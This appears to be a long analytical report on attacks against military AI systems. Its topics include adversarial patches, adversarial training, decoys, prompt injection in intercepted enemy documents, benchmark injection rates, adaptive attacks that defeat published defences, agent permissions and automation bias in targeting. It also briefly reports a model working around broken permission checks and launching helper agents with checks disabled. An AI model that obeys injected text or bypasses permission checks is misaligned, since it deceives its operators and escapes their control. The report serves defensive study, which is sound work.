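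### Would a real enemy bother?

In 2019, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warned that physical objects could now be used for cyberattacks. It gave the example of a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light. It listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, tested attacks designed to hide objects and concluded that they are a smaller risk to the US military than academic papers suggest (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*).

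In one experiment, a team used a drone to film a Jeep and printed patches with calculated patterns in the desert from heights of up to 400 feet. When the team added the patches digitally to images, the three detection models found almost nothing. The printed patches also disrupted detection at low altitude, but they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer pick out the pattern. A patch might have to be as large as a football field to work from the distances at which military aircraft operate.

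Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the model identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably are not, because successive frames look almost identical, so a patch that works in one will tend to work in the next.

Simple attacks often worked better than sophisticated ones. Software that recognises speakers by their voices was right 82% of the time on clean Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a small cut in the recording's sampling rate to 32%. The sophisticated attack was designed for transcription software, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but an enemy would still choose the simpler one. For radar, simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on top of vehicles lowered the detector's precision score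 from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on examples with reflectors raised the score to 56%.

*The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, by IQT, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, supports the sceptics with a different kind of evidence. IQT trained a detector to find ten published patches in aircraft images, and it did so almost perfectly. The detector might do worse with a pattern it was not trained on.

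RAND's own results are also evidence against the sceptics' view. On a standard set of small photographs, an attack with white-box access cut a simple classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data, and who guessed the design wrong, still cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, though RAND cautions that the photographs were unusually uniform, which may have made the model easy to imitate.

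The larger problem with applying the RAND study to command systems is that it left out decoys and network attacks. It excluded network attacks because they require a break-in first. Yet these are the main ways to deceive a planning model, which works from data rather than by viewing the landscape. The difficulty of printing a huge patch hardly affects either method.

An attacker who has broken in and can edit the planner's input could also delete the map or copy the war plan. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker with access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. This seems right for most purposes. An intruder who wants the planner to overlook a bridge can remove it from the data without computing any gradients. Calculated changes make more sense if automatic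 checks would reject a cruder edit, or if the intruder wants the planner to produce slightly bad plans for weeks without prompting an investigation.

Decoys are used constantly in Ukraine, but there appears to be no public report of a calculated perturbation against a planning system in war. An army with limited money should therefore prepare for decoys first and keep intruders away from its data second. Keeping intruders out also protects against much of the threat from calculated perturbations. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes strong cybersecurity as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

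### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns, so that it learns to give the right answer despite the attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tests this on software that steers four vehicles across an eight-by-eight grid. Each vehicle chooses its next step using 75 numbers that describe the small area around it. Without an attack, 95.8% of the vehicles reached their goals. Under the most damaging attack, a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with an ε of 0.2, only 2.5% did. One vehicle's wrong turn would block another until the whole team was stuck.

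Ahmed then altered 30% of the training inputs and penalised the software for changing its action when the input changed slightly. Ahmed also kept the version that did best under attack rather than on clean data. Success in the worst case rose to 59.2%. Further training with random noise raised it to 77.5%, averaged over three runs. Performance without an attack changed by less than one percentage point, so the main drawback was extra computing during training.

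The 2.5% figure needs careful interpretation. An attack that takes ten smaller steps is normally stronger than FGSM, yet the unprotected team had a success rate of 72.5% against it at the same ε, even when Ahmed counted the worst of five tries. The trained team's rate was 82.5%. The benefit of training therefore depends a lot on which attack the enemy uses. The test also involved only four vehicles on a tiny grid, which is much simpler than a division's supply plan.

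Chen and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since their attack defeated agents that had trained against a variety of others. Developers can retrain once they know about a new attack, and RAND considers this fairly easy for a specific example. But someone has to notice the attack first, and attackers design perturbations to avoid detection.

Other ways to harden a model reduce its accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues tried shuffling the pixels of each image in a secret order before the model received it. This made attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20%. They also considered splitting the training data among three models and keeping two in reserve in case someone stole the first. Each model then learned from less data and was easier to fool. Its accuracy under a black-box attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

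### A mathematical guarantee

Adversarial training offers no proof that the next attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does offer one, for small enough changes. The software runs the model many times on the same input, adds fresh random noise each time, and takes the action that comes up most often. If that action comes up with probability p_A (greater than one half), it stays the most common one for every perturbation δ that satisfies

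‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

The left side, ‖δ‖₂, is the overall size of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. σ is the strength of the added noise. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance along the bell curve, which is 0 for 50% and about 1.4 for 92%. With σ at 0.1 and p_A at 92%, the certified radius R is about 0.14, close to the average for Ahmed's best model.

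The guarantee does not cover the attack that stopped nearly all the vehicles. That attack changed each of the 75 inputs by up to 0.2, so its overall size could reach 0.2 × √75, or about 1.7, which is roughly twelve times the guaranteed radius.

The noise added by smoothing also reduced the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. Ahmed estimated p_A for each decision from 500 noisy copies of the input, which would slow a large model considerably. Ahmed therefore recommends using the model without smoothing, but the guarantee does not apply to the unsmoothed model.

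Even a large radius would prove only that a small change to the input cannot change the action, which may have been wrong to begin with. A decoy tank also changes the scene far more than any radius of this kind covers.

### Comparing sensors

A decoy has to match whatever the sensor measures. A plywood launcher may look real on camera but give off no heat and send no radio signals. A printed patch that works against a camera has no effect on radar. Zhang and colleagues consider combining several kinds of sensor a strong defence, because the calculated attacks they studied worked on only one kind at a time.

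The system's accuracy depends heavily on how its software combines sensor reports. A simple majority vote fails if two of three sensors are wrong together. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. RAND recommends keeping a running record of every object and matching new detections to it, even when the label changes.

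The main drawbacks of comparing sensors are expense and delay. If only a camera has recorded a mobile launcher, someone has to send a radar or a second drone to check, and the launcher may have left by then. The comparison also has to happen before an intruder can interfere, because someone who edits the merged map can make all the sensors appear to agree.

### Plans that allow for deception

Planners can also assume that some of their information is wrong and avoid plans that depend on it. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee et al., 2026) simulates the placement of 20 military assets among five bases in the Indo-Pacific. The planner chooses a placement, and a simulated enemy then focuses on the scenarios that would hurt that placement most. These steps repeat until the placement stops changing, for at most ten rounds.

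When the enemy's apparent threat pattern was deceptive, this planner recovered up to 158% in efficiency relative to an ordinary planner. The efficiency measure combines readiness, coverage of the bases and cost. The planner had no clear benefit when the threat was spread evenly or when the enemy predictably targeted the most valuable bases. In some cases with concentrated threats, it failed to settle on a placement.

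Excessive caution can also harm a mission. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) compares three planners for surveillance missions in which the threat at each location is uncertain. The ordinary planner used its single best estimate of the threats and was exposed to the enemy 241 times on average. A planner that always assumed the worst case reduced this to 90, but it gathered 78% less information because it always chose the safest action. A third planner, which started out cautious and became less so as it learned more about the threats, had 39 exposures and gathered 13% less information than the ordinary planner. All three took only tens of milliseconds per decision.

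These planners prepare for kinds of deception their designers have thought of. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) goes further by sampling many enemy responses to each plan an AI agent proposes, in invented scenarios such as an evacuation or an attack on air defences. An enemy may still find a response that the sampling missed.

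## Hidden instructions to language models and agents

An enemy can mislead a language model with ordinary sentences, without using decoys or mathematics. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as places where such text can sit. Armies are unusually exposed because they deliberately collect text written by the enemy.

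### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Well-written database software sends commands and data separately, so a customer's name cannot run as a command, whatever it contains. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token, it calculates a probability:

P(next token | developer's instructions, officer's question, document, answer so far)

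The bar means "given". The model processes all four items after it with the same weights, and nothing in the calculation prevents the model from following instructions in the last two.

Developers put markers between the parts of the model's input and train the model to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user. This makes the model less likely to follow a sentence in a document, but no training can cover every possible sentence. The model also cannot ignore the document, because the answer has to draw on it. When an officer asks for a list of the tasks in a captured order, the model should treat the commands in it as data, but when the officer asks it to fill in a form by following the notes on the form, it should follow them. An attacker tries to make commands that the model should treat as data look like instructions it should follow.

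### An intercepted supply report

Suppose a brigade intercepts an enemy supply report that lists rations for three battalions in a town. The enemy expected the interception and added a paragraph addressed to any software that summarises the file, with instructions to count one battalion and not to mention the paragraph.

1. The brigade's system stores the report. The security gateway finds no malware and lets it through.
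2. An intelligence officer asks a staff assistant, which is a language model with access to the files, to summarise enemy strength from 40 documents.
3. The assistant's software places the documents in the model's input, after the officer's question.
4. The model follows the added paragraph and writes that one battalion holds the town. The sentence looks as confident as the rest of the summary.
5. The officer copies the figure into the intelligence estimate, and planning software proposes an attack with too few troops.

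The brigade uses the assistant so that officers don't have to read all 40 documents. An officer who did open the original would see three battalions, and might also notice the strange paragraph unless the enemy had written it in white letters on a white page.

The enemy could also have falsified the ration figures, which would have fooled a human reader as well. The injection leaves the true figures in place, so the enemy's own supply staff can still use the report.

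### From a wrong summary to a wrong action

A model that only summarises can do harm only through the summaries people read. An officer might compare a summary with drone images and notice that something is wrong.

If the assistant can also search classified files, an injection could make it look up the brigade's own plans and copy details into the summary. The enemy would then be using the assistant's access to get information it has no clearance to see. It would still need a way to get the details out, such as a summary that the staff shares with an ally on a network with a lower classification.

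An agent that can send messages can itself send stolen data out of the system. One that can task sensors could move a drone away from a bridge the enemy plans to cross, and the crossing may be over before anyone asks why the drone moved. An agent can also pass a false figure or injected text to other agents, which may accept it because it comes from a trusted colleague's software.

### Which language models US forces use

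GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense's general-purpose AI service, opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. It now also offers Starshield AI's Grok for Government and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil (Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August 2026 (Military Times, 2026). A senior official said more than 2 million people used the service in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, September 2026).

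All three models may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. DefenseScoop reports that the department has cleared them for Impact Level 5, its highest cloud security level for unclassified data. Most military work at this level is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to Fortune (2026). The department says staff may use ChatGPT Mil for planning. When reporters asked whether this included military operations or targeting, an official cited the Impact Level 5 certification and did not address those uses, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

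The department has separate arrangements for classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes agreements the department reached in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle to bring their AI to Impact Levels 6 (information up to secret) and 7 (highly restricted data). Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, said it also planned to extend GenAI.mil to both levels.

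Anthropic is not among the eight companies, although the department had been using its models for classified work. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the move to other models was nearly complete. None of this shows which language models or versions Maven and NGC2 use.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with AI companies and British and American government institutes.

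In each of 41 scenarios, an agent had an innocent task, and the participant controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an injection succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and then gave a final answer that showed no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. In one scenario, much like the case of the two missing battalions, the injection had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages.

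About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The most successful technique was to imitate the model's own reasoning steps, which fits the explanation that models don't firmly separate their reasoning, their instructions and the text they read.

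The participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An enemy would usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. This is only partly convincing, because the rates also include clumsy attempts by beginners, which an intelligence service would not make.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An enemy could therefore develop an attack on a commercial model and use it against a military model it has never seen.

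Repeated attempts also help the attacker, and an enemy can make 100 attempts by planting text in 100 documents. In another Gray Swan test, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% and 99%. The lower results suggest that attacks fail in some situations however often the attacker tries, but succeed quickly in others.

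A model's resistance to attack can depend on the setting in which it runs. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Later models have done much better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers given 15 attempts on a general Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is good evidence of progress, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The browser result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so an army that connects the model to different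 tools may not get the same protection. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark. It also found that the model accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which someone forging orders could exploit.

OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust. However, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks in realistic office tasks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security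 company, has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, and the model makers have one in reporting that they have fixed them. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Many researchers test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead let attackers adapt to 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

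The team's main method was a loop. Software proposed an attack, measured how close it came to working, kept the most promising versions and changed them for the next round. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences:

- Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time.
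- MetaSecAlign is a model trained on examples of injections. Its failure rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Separate detector models try to spot injections. Three of the four failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if it calls the same tools. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

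On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers could try repeatedly, and they could see how suspicious each attempt looked to the detectors. An enemy outside a classified network gets no such feedback, though it could practise on its own copy of a published defence. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

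Adding more attacks to the training data does not always protect agents. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which doing so made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

Defences written in ordinary code have worked better than those that depend on a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Only a program that checked each answer before the user received it prevented leaks, with none in 15,000 attacks. However, it is far easier for code to find a known password in an answer than to detect a factual error, such as a report of one battalion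 instead of three.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the dangers into five kinds.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In the guidance's example, an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did it all.
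- Design and configuration risks come from how people assemble the system. It might check an agent's permissions only at start-up, for instance, and go on relying on an answer that is out of date.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Manipulation by prompt injection also belongs here.
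- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and data. One agent's false output can spread to the others, and an attacker can flood the system with work until it stops.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to find out what caused an error.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting with clearly defined tasks, widening an agent's access in stages, and reducing it if something goes wrong. Until security methods mature, they advise prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Staff can reverse an agent's mistake by deleting a bad draft, but not after the agent has sent the message and the enemy has read it.

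### How military plans compare

The agencies wrote the guidance partly for defence organisations, and one of the agencies, the NSA, is part of the Department of Defense. But the department's plans go further than the guidance advises. Agents in the Thunderforge prototype are meant to work on war plans, which are sensitive and not low-risk. The May agreements put commercial AI on secret networks, but a language model there goes against the advice only if it works as an agent.

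The priorities also differ. A department official told DefenseScoop that it was "moving at wartime speed" to get AI into use before its adversaries could adapt. According to Graham, the Pentagon's AI chief has also rejected calls for a general slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

The military has a reasonable argument for not following the advice literally. A headquarters that plans more slowly than its opponent may lose soldiers, which is worse than the money a company loses by waiting another year to automate its purchasing. Nearly everything a headquarters does is also sensitive, so the advice would leave an army hardly able to use agents at all. A more useful test is whether an agent's actions can be reversed. Thunderforge could pass if its agents only draft plans on a closed network, because those plans do nothing until an officer approves them. An agent that sends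 orders or moves sensors without approval would fail.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

Since no model reliably resists injections, Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an injection can achieve. One such design divides the work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives only the officer's request and writes a list of steps. The reader receives the intercepted documents but has no tools, and its output must follow a fixed form, such as a place, a type of unit and a number. Ordinary code then carries out the planner's steps.

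In the supply report example, an injection could not make this system send out the brigade's plans, because the planner had fixed the steps before the reader opened the report. The injection could still make the reader return "one" instead of "three". The officer would need another protection against that, such as a link from each figure to its source page.

Agents that pass work to one another need the same separation across the whole group. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a safeguard of this kind by James Peters-Gill and colleagues. No attack succeeded against it on one benchmark. On another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent alone. The experience of Nasr and colleagues is a reason to wait for tests with adaptive attacks before trusting the 0% attack success rate.

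Two models generally take longer than one, and if the second has to wait for the first, the delay may roughly double. The loss of flexibility probably adds more delay than the second model does. If the report mentions a second, unknown bridge, the planner cannot start a search for it, so the officer has to notice the bridge and make a new request.

### Permissions for agents

Least privilege can be stricter for agents than for people. The agencies recommend giving each agent credentials that expire when its job is done, applying zero-trust checks to its privileged requests, and never letting it change its own permissions. They also suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. In a headquarters, an agent that reads intercepted documents would then be unable to send messages or open unrelated war plans.

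Permission checks need to run outside the model. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with the checks turned off. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task and no attacker was involved, but an injection could exploit the same tendency.

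A single check takes a fraction of a second on a good network, but the delays add up for an agent on a poor radio link. Waits will be longest when an agent needs access that nobody foresaw and a person has to grant it.

### Approvals and records

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions qualify. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree first. This agreement offers less protection if the agents use similar models, because the competition showed that one injection can work against many models.

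The approval screen should display the actual message and its recipient, or the sensor and its new position, taken directly from the software. It should not rely on the agent's own description, because thousands of attacks in the competition made agents hide what they had done. A tired officer might still miss an error.

Human approval is the slowest of these safeguards. If an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and an officer needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking an hour's work takes 100 minutes. If only ten of the actions are consequential and the officer checks only those, it takes five minutes. This saving depends on sorting the actions correctly, and searches that look harmless individually can together leak information.

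The agencies also recommend keeping human-readable logs of every tool use and of the information the agent retrieved. Deleting a log should require a person's approval. Writing an entry hardly slows the agent, although sending long logs over a weak link leaves less capacity for other traffic. Reading the logs is the main burden, as it is with the logs of human users, and Dziemian and colleagues consider it too difficult for people to do effectively.

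If the record is complete, investigators who find the false paragraph in the supply report can trace every summary and plan that drew on it. They can then correct the estimate and return the drone to the bridge, but the bridge will already have gone unwatched for hours.

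## What a compromise would do to military operations

A compromised command system can harm an army in four ways. People may believe a false output or disbelieve a true one. The system may be slow or unavailable when they need it. The enemy may also read its predictions and plan around them. One attack can cause several of these harms, since a staff that finds one false report is likely to doubt later true ones.

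There appears to be no public case of a hacked AI command system deciding a battle. The best evidence on the effects of such a hack comes from experiments, a wargame and military accidents that had other causes.

### People believe a false output

An intruder who marks a destroyed bridge as intact can mislead several parts of a force at once. Route-planning software sends a tank company to the bridge because it lies on the shortest road, and the company has to turn round on a narrow road in view of enemy drones. The fuel trucks that should have met it on the far bank are also in the wrong place, because the supply software used the same false entry. An officer who compares the two plans will not detect the error, since the plans agree.

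Supply errors take longer to show. If an intruder lowers the forecast of how many shells an artillery battery will fire, the battery runs short two or three days later, and by then the shortage looks like ordinary bad planning. But a supply officer usually has time to call the battery and ask how many shells it has.

Air defence crews may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. If the system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, they may shoot it down, and if it labels an enemy missile as friendly, they may let it through. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery that nobody had tampered with shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers accepted the classification.

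Corrupted forecasts are probably the hardest false outputs to catch. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated, so a staff has no baseline for spotting a tampered forecast.

### An invented day of targeting

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the people who review targets. Software nominates N targets in a day. A share e of them are wrong, for example because the building is a school, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. Then:

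wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

A hypothetical headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations, of which 2% are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, leaving 10 wrong strikes (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5). If an intruder tampers with the data and raises the share of wrong nominations to 5%, and reviewers still catch half, the number of wrong strikes rises to 25.

| Share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch | Wrong strikes before tampering (2% wrong) | Wrong strikes after tampering (5% wrong) |
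|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 16 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.5 |

To keep wrong strikes at the original 10, the reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors instead of 50%, without knowing that anything had changed.

The catch rate would probably change, because an intruder can choose which errors to plant. The plausibility of those errors matters about as much as their number. If the 30 added errors look plausible and reviewers catch 20% of them, the total is 34 wrong strikes instead of 25. If the errors are crude and reviewers catch 90%, the total is 13.

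*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the joint US-Israeli attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of Maven. If the targets had been reviewed one at a time over those 24 hours, each review could have lasted about 86 seconds. That is enough time to read a summary and look at a picture, but not to ask for a new picture.

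Eighty-six seconds per target is a calculated rate, so actual review times may have differed. A headquarters can run many review lines at once, and 21 lines working around the clock could give each target half an hour. Many of the first day's targets had probably been on lists for years, so staff could have checked them long before the war. After a month the total had reached 13,000, or roughly 430 a day. At that rate a single line would have about 200 seconds per target, but presumably a larger share of those targets were new than on the first day.

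Some reviews do seem to be very short. Intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham (2024) of +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender, an Israeli system that flags people as suspected militants. They said they mostly checked that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

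### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike is the best-documented recent case of bad data in a fast, AI-assisted targeting process, though no published account alleges that hackers were involved.

Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded, though other counts differ somewhat. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. President Trump said "I don't think it was us" and had not read the Pentagon's report (Associated Press, 2026). Several news organisations, citing US officials, report that American forces carried out the strike.

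The error seems to have begun years earlier. In 2013 the school and the base were part of one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. An American analyst noted the change in 2019, but nobody acted on the note because the relevant systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. Analysts could not update every record before the strikes began, and one source told CNN that the information "was obviously old."

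AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. Senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets in the war and helped choose the weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). But former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

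A Chinese summary of later American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), may help to reconcile these accounts. In its account, Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

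If that is right, people made the original mistake, and the software contributed because some of them thought it was checking for such mistakes. This would be a failure of procurement and training as much as of technology. The failure is also easy to repeat, because a tool that merges many sources into one clean map looks as though it has already compared them.

Accounts of the language model's role also conflict. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting targets. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played in the strike and said that a human makes the final decision.

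The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to O'Connor, the department still had not released them by 26 November.

In November, Vals, which evaluates AI models, ran simulations in which Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran a military target 69–72% of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This is weak evidence about what happened in February, when the military was using an earlier model inside a larger system. But after this result, it is hard to recommend a language model as a final check for mistakes people missed.

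A reviewer cannot distinguish a record that nobody updated from one that an intruder has quietly restored to an older version, and would not see the analyst's note in either case. An enemy might cause a strike like the one at Minab on purpose, because tricking an opponent into bombing a school could drive away the opponent's allies, while hiding a bunker from the target list protects only that bunker. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, and Iran's ambassador used America's military AI as an argument against the United States in the Security Council in November.

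### How often people catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment on this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst.

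People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

This is a concern for an army that is adding users quickly. A soldier who has taken a short course on Maven and seen it work well for a month may be at the stage where people trust such a system too much. The study's participants were members of the public, though, and a trained intelligence officer might behave differently.

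*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested how people respond to deliberately unreliable advice from a robot. More than 500 students and online volunteers briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to say which kind a given image showed and whether to strike. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

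The 50% catch rate in the invented headquarters therefore looks optimistic. A reviewer who would identify 70% of the wrong targets unaided, but defers to the software in 60% of those cases, catches only 28%. At an error rate of 5%, that means 36 wrong strikes instead of 25.

The problem is probably less severe in careful staff work than in the experiment. Participants saw each image only briefly and had little reason to trust their memory, so it was reasonable for them to consider a second opinion. A targeting officer can zoom in, open the file and ask a colleague. But an officer with 86 seconds per target has less time for these checks, which makes the situation more like the experiment.

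Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice impaired their judgements more when they received it before making their own judgement than when they received it afterwards. A headquarters could therefore have a reviewer write down what an image shows before seeing the software's label. This takes time, and the reviewer's judgement is not really independent if they have already seen the target on the shared map.

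Besides automation bias, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists action bias (a preference for doing something over doing nothing) and the influence of how a system frames a choice. A screen that shows a ranked list of targets with an approval button beside each frames the question as which targets to strike, rather than whether the list should be that long.

### People disbelieve a true output

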